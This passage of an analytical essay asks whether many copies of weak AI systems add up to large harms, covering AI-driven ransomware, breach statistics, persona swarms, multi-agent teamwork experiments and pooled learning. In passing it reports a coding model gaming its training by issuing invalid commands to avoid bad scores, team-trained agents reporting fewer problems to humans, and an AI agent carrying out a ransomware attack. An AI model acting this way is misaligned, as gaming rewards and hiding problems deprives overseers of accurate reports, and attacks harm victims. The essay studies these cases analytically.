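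It is unclear how far the autumn's attacks count as evidence about narrow systems. Criminals have long used simple scripts to try lists of stolen passwords, and that part of the work needs no general ability, but adapting to an obstacle does. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. Even so, the agent seems to have made basic mistakes. The bitcoin address it gave for the ransom may have been invented, and it encrypted the victim's data in a way that did not allow recovery. The victim would have had little reason to pay, but still lost the data. Causing damage may take less competence than profiting from it. If so, having many copies is more useful to someone who only wants to cause damage.

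### Japan's breach reports

Figures from Japan suggest how quickly the total can grow. Companies there must report leaks of personal information within three to five days of discovering them. The Nippon.com article *Double Trouble* gives the regulator's preliminary counts as fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026 and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The October rate is about 52 a day, more than seven times the spring rate. Since April, the breaches have exposed some 260 million personal records, over twice Japan's population, which means many people must appear more than once.

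Of the 830 October incidents, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, but four affected more than ten million each, for a total of at least 40 million records. Many small successes therefore account for only part of the harm. One successful attack can also produce many reports if it hits a company that others depend on. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes a ransomware attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier that cut off services for 495 companies and public bodies. One of them, a frozen-food distributor, had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners.

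Investigators think AI tools played a part in many of the breaches, but the counts do not show how many, or how many copies the attackers ran. More attempts, better models and greater dependence on shared suppliers could each produce the same rise. The harm is also far from catastrophic. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, before the autumn rise. It classed 80 of them as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

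### Fake personas

Influence campaigns also depend on volume, but it is harder to tell whether an attempt has worked. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of large groups of AI-run personas that keep lasting identities on social media, join real communities and adjust their messages to the response. Such personas could make a fringe opinion look widely shared. The article offers a warning and policy proposals, not an experiment. The personas it describes also coordinate, so they are more than independent copies.

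Earlier studies give reason to doubt that sending many messages changes opinion much. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, studied the accounts that a Russian organisation ran on Twitter before the 2016 US election. About 1% of users received 70% of the exposure, mostly people who already identified strongly as Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

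Sending a million copies of a message has no effect if the message does not affect the people who read it. However, the Russian accounts were run by people, whereas an AI persona can hold a long conversation with each target. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that a single conversation with a language model could move opinions by several percentage points. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, while a persona on social media must first get a stranger to keep talking. That requires conversational skill, which the clumsy fraud program does not have.

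The warning about false consensus is harder to dismiss on this evidence, because the number of personas itself misleads people. A thousand crude accounts repeating one opinion might make readers think it is widely held, even if none of the accounts persuades anyone of it. Platforms can respond by removing accounts that look alike, as copies of a weak system are likely to.

### Competition for a shared resource

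Copies can also cause harm together even when none is meant to. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this with very weak models (124 million to 410 million weights). Seven agents shared a resource that could serve only a fixed number at a time, like seven electric cars sharing a few charging points. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back, without knowing the resource's capacity or the number of other agents. If the resource could serve all the agents that tried, they each gained a point and the rest each lost one. If too many tried, the resource was overloaded and the agents that had held back gained the point instead.

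Each agent's language model was given the number of agents that had tried in recent rounds and predicted how many would try next. A separate setting determined how far the agent followed the prediction or did the opposite. Johnson compared five populations, from identical agents that made random choices to different models that learned from their scores and formed groups with similar agents.

The results depended on what share of the agents the resource could serve. When it could serve more than about 60% of them, the two most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it, but when it could serve less than about 50%, they overloaded it more often than the simple random agents did. With room for only one of the seven agents, the population that formed groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. If seven agents each tried to use it with probability 1/7, they would overload it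 in about 26% of rounds.

Agents that react to the same information tend to move together, so they can overload a shared resource. In the most sophisticated population, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Either group fit when the resource had room for four, but overloaded it when there was room for only two. Some agents benefited from the failure. When there was room for only one, those that followed their model's prediction won 84% of the time, so they had no reason to change based on their scores.

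Identical agents produced both the best and the worst results under scarcity, and having the same weights did no harm until the agents adapted to the same signal. The best results came from agents that chose at random, but Johnson had set their chance of trying to exactly C/N, which required knowing both numbers. The worst came from agents that learned from their scores, because all seven could end up making the same choice.

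When a resource is fixed, adding identical copies lowers the ratio of places to agents. Five agents that share four places have a ratio of 0.8, and twenty have a ratio of 0.2. Johnson found a crossover near 0.5 with 7, 11 and 15 agents, so in that sense there is a population threshold. Populations of thousands remain untested. The agents could also take only two actions, and Johnson programmed in their tendency to form groups. Greater ability may not solve the problem. Johnson cites a related experiment in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at the same game than the small models.

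The people who respond to attacks are also a limited resource. Of the 1,831 reports that the NCSC received, 337 needed its support. Suppose it had enough staff to support 400 cases a year. It could have handled all 337, but if such cases rose sevenfold, as breach reports did in Japan, it could handle only about one in six. The danger point may differ from the 0.5 in Johnson's game, but every extra copy that causes an incident brings responders closer to it, however weak the copy is.

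## Does a team of copies outperform a single copy?

Independent copies waste much of their effort because no copy knows what the others have tried. A team can avoid this by dividing the job and sharing findings, so that one copy's discovery or dead end saves the others time. The copies can also check one another's work.

Checking matters most on long jobs. A copy that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time. If a second copy reviews every step and corrects four mistakes in five, mistakes remain in only 1% of steps, and the success rate rises to 82%. But a reviewer with the same weights may overlook the same mistakes. If it corrects only one in five, the success rate rises to just 44%.

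Cooperation also has drawbacks. Copies use computation to write and read messages instead of doing the job. Two copies may do the same piece of work without noticing, and pieces that work separately may conflict when someone merges them. A single copy avoids these problems because everything it has read and done is in one place.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the parts of a job that have to happen in sequence limit how much extra processors can speed it up. The same applies to copies. If the sequential parts take a share s of the time one copy needs for the whole job, and n copies divide the rest evenly, the team finishes faster by a factor of

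1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose 5% of a job can't be divided among copies, for instance because one copy has to plan the job at the start and assemble the results at the end. Ten copies then finish about 6.9 times faster than one, 100 copies 16.8 times faster and 1,000 copies 19.6 times faster. As more copies are added, the speedup approaches a limit of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times.

The formula overestimates the speedup because it leaves out any extra work that extra copies create. Suppose that merging each copy's results adds 0.1% of the original time, and that the merges must happen one after another. The fastest team then has about 31 copies and finishes about nine times faster than one copy. A team of 100 is only about six times faster, and a team of 1,000 takes slightly longer than a single copy.

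Amdahl's law is about speed, but under a deadline a faster team gets more done, so speed can also improve the result.

### Agensh: from 1 to 1,024 agents

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested this on an unusually large scale, running up to 1,024 agents on one programming job with no agent in charge. All of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and received the same instructions apart from an identification number, so they were copies in the strict sense.

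The agents coordinated in three ways. A shared workspace held the code and recorded every change. A messaging system carried announcements to the team and urgent messages between two agents. A board of short notes listed confirmed facts, failed approaches and the piece of work each agent had claimed. Each agent looked for a task that still needed doing, claimed it on the board, wrote the code, tested it, merged it into the shared version and then looked for another.

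The jobs came from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. They can run the original and study its behaviour, but cannot read its code or use the internet. Hidden tests measure how closely the new program matches the original. Zhan and colleagues chose the five hardest of the benchmark's 200 programs and gave each team six hours. They ran the 1,024-agent team only on pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

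| Agents | Mean of five programs | Gain per doubling | Pandoc alone | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | – | 33.89% | – |
| 8 | 20.68% | 0.46 points | – | – |
| 32 | 26.52% | 2.92 points | – | – |
| 128 | 28.78% | 1.13 points | 50.94% | 2.44 points |
| 1,024 | – | – | 55.06% | 1.37 points |

The gain per doubling is the rise in the pass rate since the previous result, divided by the number of times the team doubled in size in between. On average across the five programs, this gain rose and then fell. The first three doublings added little, the next two added almost three points each, and the two after that added just over one point each. On pandoc, the later doublings also added less than the earlier ones.

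The gain falls much more steeply when measured per added agent. On pandoc, the first 127 extra agents raised the pass rate by about 0.13 points each, and the next 896 by about 0.005 points each. Pandoc was also a favourable case, since its pass rate rose by 17 points with 128 agents, compared with an average of 9.5 points across the five programs.

Larger teams made progress sooner. On pandoc, the team of 128 had passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour check. Zhan and colleagues launched the agents one at a time, so only about 60 of the 128 had started by then. The team of 32 reached 30% at the one-hour check and the team of eight at 90 minutes. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours.

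The agents' logs contain examples of useful cooperation. While rebuilding the programming language PHP, several agents approved a contribution before another found an input on which it failed. They withdrew their approval, and the agent that wrote the code fixed the fault. In the team of 1,024, some agents specialised in merging other agents' work. One agent would contact several of these specialists, hand its code to the first to reply and cancel the other requests. These examples show that copies can organise themselves without a leader, but they do not show how much each habit contributed to the score.

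Agensh shows that many copies can get more done in six hours than one copy can, but not that cooperation is a good use of computing power. Judging by the launch schedule, the 1,024 agents worked for about 4,800 hours in total, about 800 times as long as the single agent. Zhan and colleagues did not compare a team with one agent given as many tokens, or with the best program from the same number of agents working independently.

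### One copy with the same computing power

Anyone who can run eight cooperating copies could instead run one copy for eight times as long, or run eight copies independently and choose the best answer. A fair test therefore compares the team with these alternatives using the same total computing power. Otherwise, the team may do better only because it used more computing power.

Under the rule in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a team gets credit for a gain only over an alternative that used at least as many resources. If an alternative that used no more resources does equally well or better, cooperation has brought no benefit.

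The rule changes how to read one common experiment, a debate in which five copies answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses results for 14 combinations of model and test from an earlier study by Choi and colleagues. On average, a majority vote among the five answers given before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate took more computation than the vote and lowered the team's accuracy to 71.5%, which was still higher than the 67.0% for a single answer.

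Like the amount of reading described earlier, the number of tokens used in a debate grows much faster than the number of copies. If each reply is as long as the question, a debate in which five copies each answer twice uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. The same debate with 50 copies uses as many tokens as 1,325 separate answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then compared the results of nine published studies. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than alternatives that sampled several answers or had a matching budget. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared once the single model could also give several answers.

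There is a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion alone. If all the copies read the same question, their messages cannot add information about the answer beyond what the question already contains. Discussion may still improve their reasoning, but it then has to be compared with other uses of the same computation. It can add information only if the copies hold different evidence, such as different documents, and even then it may not help. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, copies that each saw part of the evidence did worse after debating than random guessing among four answers would have done.

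Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested five kinds of team against a single agent on questions that require several linked facts, giving the single agent as many tokens for thinking as the whole team. Across models from three families, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless its ability to use the text it was given was sufficiently impaired. This exception could favour teams of weak copies, since a system that loses track of long texts may do better when each copy handles a short one.

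### Avalon-M1: a model trained for teamwork

Most of these teams used models that nobody had trained to work together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do so. It has 120 billion weights, with 12 billion active for each token, and is well behind the leading models. One copy acts as chief executive, plans the work and hires up to eight specialists, which are copies of the same model with different instructions. In training, all members of a team received the same reward for its result. This improved their teamwork, but in two of three tests it also made them less likely to report problems to humans.

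Zarov and colleagues compared the team of eight specialists with a single agent. For a fairer comparison, they also tested a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team, and eight independent agents, with another copy of the model choosing among their answers.

| Task | One agent | Team | One agent, same tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
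| Mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Finding facts by search | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Repairing software | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Working in a computer terminal | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the proofs, the team did much better than one agent working normally, but a single agent did almost as well when given the same number of tokens as the team. Across the 11 tests on which the team beat the single agent, giving the single agent those extra tokens produced about four fifths of the team's gain. Smaller teams did better than the full team on the proofs: two specialists scored 43.7% and four scored 45.2%.

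The full team did not help with coding. It did worse than one agent on two of the three coding tests, and on ProgramBench it scored 31.2% against the single agent's 30.6%. A team of two specialists repaired more software than a single agent (35.3%), but the advantage disappeared as the team grew. The contrast with Agensh may come from the model, the tasks or how the agents coordinated, so neither result gives a general rule for programming.

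The independent agents did best at finding facts, where one of eight searches often succeeds and the model can recognise the right answer. The team did best on JobBench, where the agents had to combine different pieces of work. Averaged over 14 tests, the team was less than a point ahead of the independent agents.

On long training tasks, coordination rose from 12% of the agents' working time with one specialist to 30% with eight. If each link between two agents takes 12% of each one's time, agents in a team of nine would spend 96% of their time on coordination if everybody talked to everybody, but an average of only 21% if each specialist talked only to a superior. The measured 30% is much closer to the second figure. During training, the chief executive also began to appoint lead engineers, whose work the others used as a reference.

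### Why speed still matters

At equal computing power, the main advantage of Avalon-M1's team was speed. The team took about 48 minutes per proof problem, while the single agent with the same number of tokens took 132. Across 12 tests, the single agent took about three times as long as the team on average, and the independent agents took nearly twice as long. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from a fixed writing speed of 50 tokens a second, so delays on busy servers did not affect the comparison.

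A single agent has to write all its tokens one after another. On most tests, only 26% to 50% of the team's tokens belonged to the longest chain of steps in which each had to wait for the one before. For nine agents, Amdahl's formula then gives roughly 17% to 44% as the share of the work that can't be split among copies. If that share stayed the same, even an unlimited number of copies would work only about 2.3 to 6 times as fast as one.

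A team needs time to get started. When Zarov and colleagues limited research to three minutes, the team did worse than a single agent because it spent too much time on planning and hiring. With five minutes or more, it did better. On research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, teams of two and four specialists overtook the single agent after about 25 minutes but finished only about one point ahead, and the team of eight finished slightly behind.

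Speed can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose one copy needs 30 hours to work its way through a company's network, and the company would discover it after 12 hours. A team that works three times as fast would finish in 10 hours, before the company discovered it, even if it used the same number of tokens as the single copy. This differs from the earlier case of many independent attempts because each step may depend on what the last one revealed.

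### When dividing the work makes things worse

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, with matched computing budgets. On average the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agents, but the results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse, relative to the single agent's score.

The largest gain came in financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Three agents could work in parallel, one on regulation and news, another on company filings and a third on the effects on operations, while a lead agent combined their findings.

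The largest loss came in a planning test based on the game Minecraft, where each action changes what the next one should be. A single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, a team with a lead agent 28.2%, and a team whose members worked separately 17.0%. To build a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team split the task among three agents, but only one did necessary work. Another researched the recipe, which any agent could look up at once, and the third checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

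Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to help when a single agent solved less than about 45% of the tasks, and to worsen results when it solved more. If this pattern holds generally, weak copies have the most to gain from working together. But the statistical effect behind the threshold disappeared under a stricter test, and Kim and colleagues offer the threshold only as a practical guide. Their teams also had at most four agents, so we can infer little from the results about groups of thousands.

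*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the threshold on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. One agent in each team talked to the customer and planned, another used the company's database, and a third advised on policy. A separate model played the customer. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower on average.

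In two of these combinations, the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time, so the 45% rule predicted that a team would help. Instead, the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, one team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still did worse.

Customers reveal what they want bit by bit, so nobody can divide the work in advance. About three quarters of the teams' total loss came from conversations in which they ran out of tokens. But these teams were also unusually poorly designed. The planning agent could not see how the database tools worked, and when it ordered a change, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Showing the planner the tools raised that rate to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment.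 Their results are therefore better evidence against this kind of team than against teams in general.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI used far more agents in September 2026 to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and assigned different versions of the problem to different groups. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, found a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The proof shows that a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

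The agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so most of what they wrote was not messages to one another. Willison's $15 million cost estimate covers the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on all the problems it tried. At the same price per token, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million. This fits Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), in which OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

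The run shows what a large team can do quickly. At 50 tokens a second, one agent would need about 82 years to write 130 billion tokens. But OpenAI does not report trying the same problem with a single agent or with 10,000 independent ones, so it is unclear how many of the agents were necessary or what their messages to one another contributed.

The researchers also did part of the coordinating. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, used its coding agent Codex to collect their most useful ideas, and passed these to other groups, including the one that succeeded. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working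 under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The model's capability matters as much as the number of agents. OpenAI used an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a further trained version during the run. A team of 10,000 copies of a weak model might exchange as many messages without producing any useful ideas.

### Teams of weak copies

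Small language models provide more relevant evidence. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a team around a model with 8 billion weights. One copy planned the work and instructed three helpers, which could search the web, run programs or read files. The planner kept a short record of progress so it did not have to reread everything at each step.

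The team and a single agent with 32 billion weights and the same tools both scored 23.0% on a test of everyday research tasks. The team did better on competition mathematics (55% against 45%) and slightly worse on two other tests. Neither scored above 7% on a very difficult set of expert questions. The team also beat a single copy of the small model with the same tools, which scored 40% on the mathematics, while using about 43% fewer tokens. This is a rare gain from teamwork that extra computing power cannot explain.

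Most of the benefit came from the planner. When it reasoned step by step, the team scored 23.0% on the research tasks with helpers of 1.7 billion weights and 23.6% with helpers of 32 billion. Without that reasoning, the smallest helpers lowered the score to 7.9%. Very weak copies can therefore be useful if a better system divides the job into parts they can handle. But the team had only three helpers, and their different tools also helped. The experiment does not show what a thousand of the smallest copies could do without a better planner.

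Weak copies may also gain more from discussion than strong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models a debate in which each round corrects some wrong copies and misleads some right ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong copy has a 30% chance of becoming right and a right copy has a 20% chance of becoming wrong. Over many rounds, the share of right copies moves towards 60%. A group that starts at 40% improves to 50% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 70%. The model assumes that these chances stay the same however many copies are right. If copies tend to follow the majority, a group of weak ones may agree on a wrong answer instead.

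Copies also need some ability to work together. Yang and Shi cite a study by Li and colleagues, which found that small models below a minimum level of capability fail to collaborate. Above that level, more capable models do not always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of ten copies of the same model in a setting where helping others had no downside. Copies of OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while copies of the more capable o3 achieved 17%. Across eight models, general capability had no clear relation to cooperation.

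*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) similarly found that models that do well alone can do much worse on simple joint tasks. Training may help. Two comparable models without Avalon-M1's training did worse on average as teams than alone when they used its team system, although they may just have been unfamiliar with the system. A narrow program that cannot communicate would need another way to coordinate its copies.

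Ordinary software can divide the work among copies when the pieces of a job are known in advance. For the fraud program, a list could assign each address to one copy, so that no two write to the same person. This costs almost nothing and needs no messages between copies, but it only prevents duplication. The experiments with language models show that whether collaboration works better as numbers rise, as Crawley and Tanaka assume, depends heavily on the task and on who coordinates the work.

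Reliable checking could help weak copies more than discussion would. A copy that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step job only about once in 1,250 attempts. If four in five mistakes are found and corrected, the success rate rises to 29%. Another copy of the same system may not be able to check that well, because it is likely to miss the same mistakes. Ordinary software sometimes can, for example by testing whether a program runs. Any mistake the software finds must still be corrected.

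## Does pooled learning make up for slow learning?

The copies in most of these teams shared findings but did not become more skilled, because their weights stayed the same while they worked. Pooled learning, which uses the experience of many copies to improve all of them, could remove that limit and let a system that learns slowly gain a skill in a short time.

Digital copies can pool their learning in a way that people cannot. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). The knowledge in an analogue computer, such as a brain, depends on the quirks of its own hardware and is lost when that hardware dies. To pass the knowledge on, a person has to produce examples for a learner to imitate, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Digital copies have identical weights, so a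 change that helps one copy can be applied to all the others. Thousands of copies can each learn from different data and then average their weight changes.

Hinton has also roughly estimated how much more information copies can share than people can. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their weights. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of his views, reports his estimate that a sentence carries only about 100 bits. One exchange between copies therefore carries as many bits as ten billion sentences, which would take a person nearly 1,300 years to say at one every four seconds. But bits are a poor measure of useful knowledge. Much of the weight change that follows a single conversation reflects the quirks of that conversation, and one sentence can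 pass on a discovery that took years to make.

### Four ways to pool learning

In the method Hinton describes, copies share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. After a copy has done some work, a training program calculates how each weight should change for the copy to do better next time. Suppose the changes calculated for one weight in three copies are +0.03, +0.01 and −0.01. A central server averages them, and every copy then changes that weight by +0.01. If the copies all started from the same weights and each change is a single small step, the result is the same as if one copy had learned from the work of all three.

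Developers can also collect records from all the copies and train one model on them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it to everyone. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of Composer's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

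These gains are small, partly because users' reactions are a noisy signal. Composer also learned some wrong lessons. Cursor at first discarded any session in which Composer gave an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by giving invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar cycle, except that the developer first extracts general lessons from users' sessions and then trains the model on those lessons.

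A third method is to let copies train separately for a long time and then merge their weights. This is riskier than averaging after every step, because each copy's changes depend on the rest of the network staying as it was. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, both weights are 1, and the correct output is 2. One copy doubles the first weight and another doubles the second, so each now gives the correct output. But applying both changes to one model gives 4, and averaging the two copies' weights gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

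O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied how updates damage one another. They taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when it cools, and merged each update into the weights before starting on the next fact. When they trained the model by repeating each fact, by the end it could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%. A technique meant to keep the updates from interfering with one another made little difference. Some of the lost knowledge remained in the model. Even when it failed every question about a fact, it often still rated the sentence stating that fact as more likely than it had before training. The experiment updated a single model in sequence, so it does not directly test merging updates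 from many copies, but what each copy learned would also have to survive the other copies' updates.

In the fourth method, copies write down what they have learned, as the Agensh agents did on their shared board, and other copies read the notes before they start work. The weights do not change. *Learning on the Job* (2026) applies this idea to feedback that agents receive in use. Notes work well for simple facts. When O'Neill and colleagues put a fact into the original model's prompt, the model answered 91% of questions about that fact correctly, although the marking was more lenient than for the 46% above.

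Notes are also the easiest method for someone who rents a model and can't change its weights. But each copy has to find and read the right notes every time, and skills such as recognising a face or keeping one's balance are hard to write down. Copies that share only notes teach one another through language, as people do, so they lose most of the advantage Hinton describes.

### Steinhardt's estimate of learning speed

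In his 2023 forecast, Steinhardt also made an argument about pooled learning, which he credited to Hinton. He estimated that by 2030, copies of one language model could gain 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in a day. A million copies working at human speed for a day would gain a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which he rounded down.

Steinhardt expected a million copies for two reasons. First, a company with enough chips to train the model could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed. Second, he expected enough demand to keep a million copies busy. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he guessed that they received about 50,000 person-days of text a day. Twenty times as many users would receive about a million. By the same conversion, GPT-5 produced far more than that in 2025, about 26 million person-days a day.

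The estimate also assumes that the developer can collect useful feedback from this work, and that training can use a million copies' experience at once without much waste. Steinhardt supported the second assumption by noting that developers already trained models on batches of millions of tokens. But he was counting experience, and a system may learn much less than a person does from each hour of it. If it needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, a million copies gain about 2.7 years of human learning a day. If it needs a million times as much, they learn only as much each day as one person does.

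### The case that these systems learn too slowly

Some estimates of the gap are that large. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that AI models are one-millionth as data-efficient as humans during training. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, whereas developers train models on trillions. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen about 280,000 times as many words as such a child.

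Frank also found that children get better at learning. He used parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children and modelled the odds that a child uses a given word as proportional to age raised to a power. That power would be 1 if children only accumulated experience at a steady rate. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 the odds rise about 1,550-fold when age doubles. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later they can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

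Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. On a comparable scale, the models' power was about 1. They kept improving but did not become better learners, even though their data resembled the children's. More copies would give such a system more data without making it a better learner. The evidence that children's learning accelerates comes from a statistical model and parents' reports, so it does not show what causes the acceleration. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that models trained on transcripts of individual children's experience scale acceptably on grammar but less well on meaning and world knowledge.

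The second part of the objection is that most systems stop learning once they are in use. A person who makes a mistake at work can avoid it the next day, but a model will keep making the same mistake until somebody retrains it. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, the researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that today's systems depend on human experts to collect data and rebuild them when conditions change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that retraining a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago.

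So more copies could answer only part of the objection, by supplying the large amount of experience that learning requires. The copies may also gain little from each new lesson, lose older lessons when they learn new ones, and need people to run the whole process.

One reply is that a three-year-old is a poor standard of comparison, because a large model also learns many languages, programming and much of recorded science, while the child learns from sight and touch as well as words. Another is that a model can use a new word or rule as soon as it appears in the text it is reading. Patel describes a common view at AI companies that this ability matters more than efficiency in training, because a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Perhaps a model could keep six months of work experience in the text it reads.

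Some people in the industry also expect a solution to forgetting. Transformer reports that Amodei thought continual learning might be easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. O'Neill and colleagues' results from July 2026 show how far standard methods still fell short on small open models, but they do not rule out better methods at the leading companies.

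Continual learning may be easier for narrow systems, since they have less to forget. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on a system that predicts when machines at the engineering company Bosch will need maintenance. The system had to learn 25 product configurations over five years without forgetting earlier ones, and the factory produced too much sensor data to store it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with simpler ways of updating the model. This result is a better guide to narrow systems than results from chatbots, although maintenance data arrives steadily and nobody is trying to mislead the system.

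### When more copies are enough

Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a skill and an AI system needs 1,000 times as much experience, or a million hours. One copy would take 114 years, but 10,000 copies practising at the same time would gather a million hours of experience in 100 hours, or about four days. For software, this could be cheap. If each copy wrote 10 tokens a second at GPT-6 Luna's price, the text would cost about $18,000, not including training.

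This assumes that every hour teaches the system something new. Copies with the same weights tend to try similar things, and if they work on similar tasks, most of their experience repeats what the system already knows. If only 1% of it is new, the 10,000 copies need 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months.

In general, the time needed is the person's time multiplied by the system's disadvantage, divided by the number of copies and by the share of their experience that is new. The table shows the results for a skill that a person learns in 1,000 hours.

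| Experience needed, compared with a person | Share that is new | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 100% | 100 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 times | 1% | 14 months | 100 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | 100% | 11 years | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | 1% | 1,100 years | 11 years |

Pooled learning can make up for slow learning even when the system is a very poor learner, but only if the number of copies is large relative to the system's learning disadvantage and their experience varies enough. Developers can increase this variety by giving copies different tasks or rewarding them for trying new approaches.

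A million copies of the fraud program find as many victims in a day as one copy would find in 2,700 years. If somebody recorded which messages worked and trained the program on the results, it could learn within days what one copy could never learn in practice. But the program's owner would need access to its weights and a way to train them, and running more copies doesn't provide either.

### Why learning still takes many rounds

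The table's most optimistic entry, one hour with a million copies, is almost certainly wrong for a skill the system learns by trial and error. It would be right only if a million copies learned as much in one hour as one copy learns in a million hours. But a single copy can use what it learned in the first hour to practise better in the second, while a million copies practising in the same hour all start with the same weaknesses.

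In each training step, the program calculates a weight change for each example in a batch, then applies the average. A small batch gives an unreliable average, so doubling the batch makes each step much more useful. Once the batch is large enough for the average to be nearly right, adding more examples changes the average very little.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this trade-off with two quantities. Smin is the smallest number of steps that could reach a given level of skill, however large the batches. Emin is the smallest number of examples that could reach it, however many steps that takes. The critical batch size is Bc = Emin ÷ Smin, and the steps and data that training actually needs are

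steps = Smin (1 + Bc/B)

data = Emin (1 + B/Bc)

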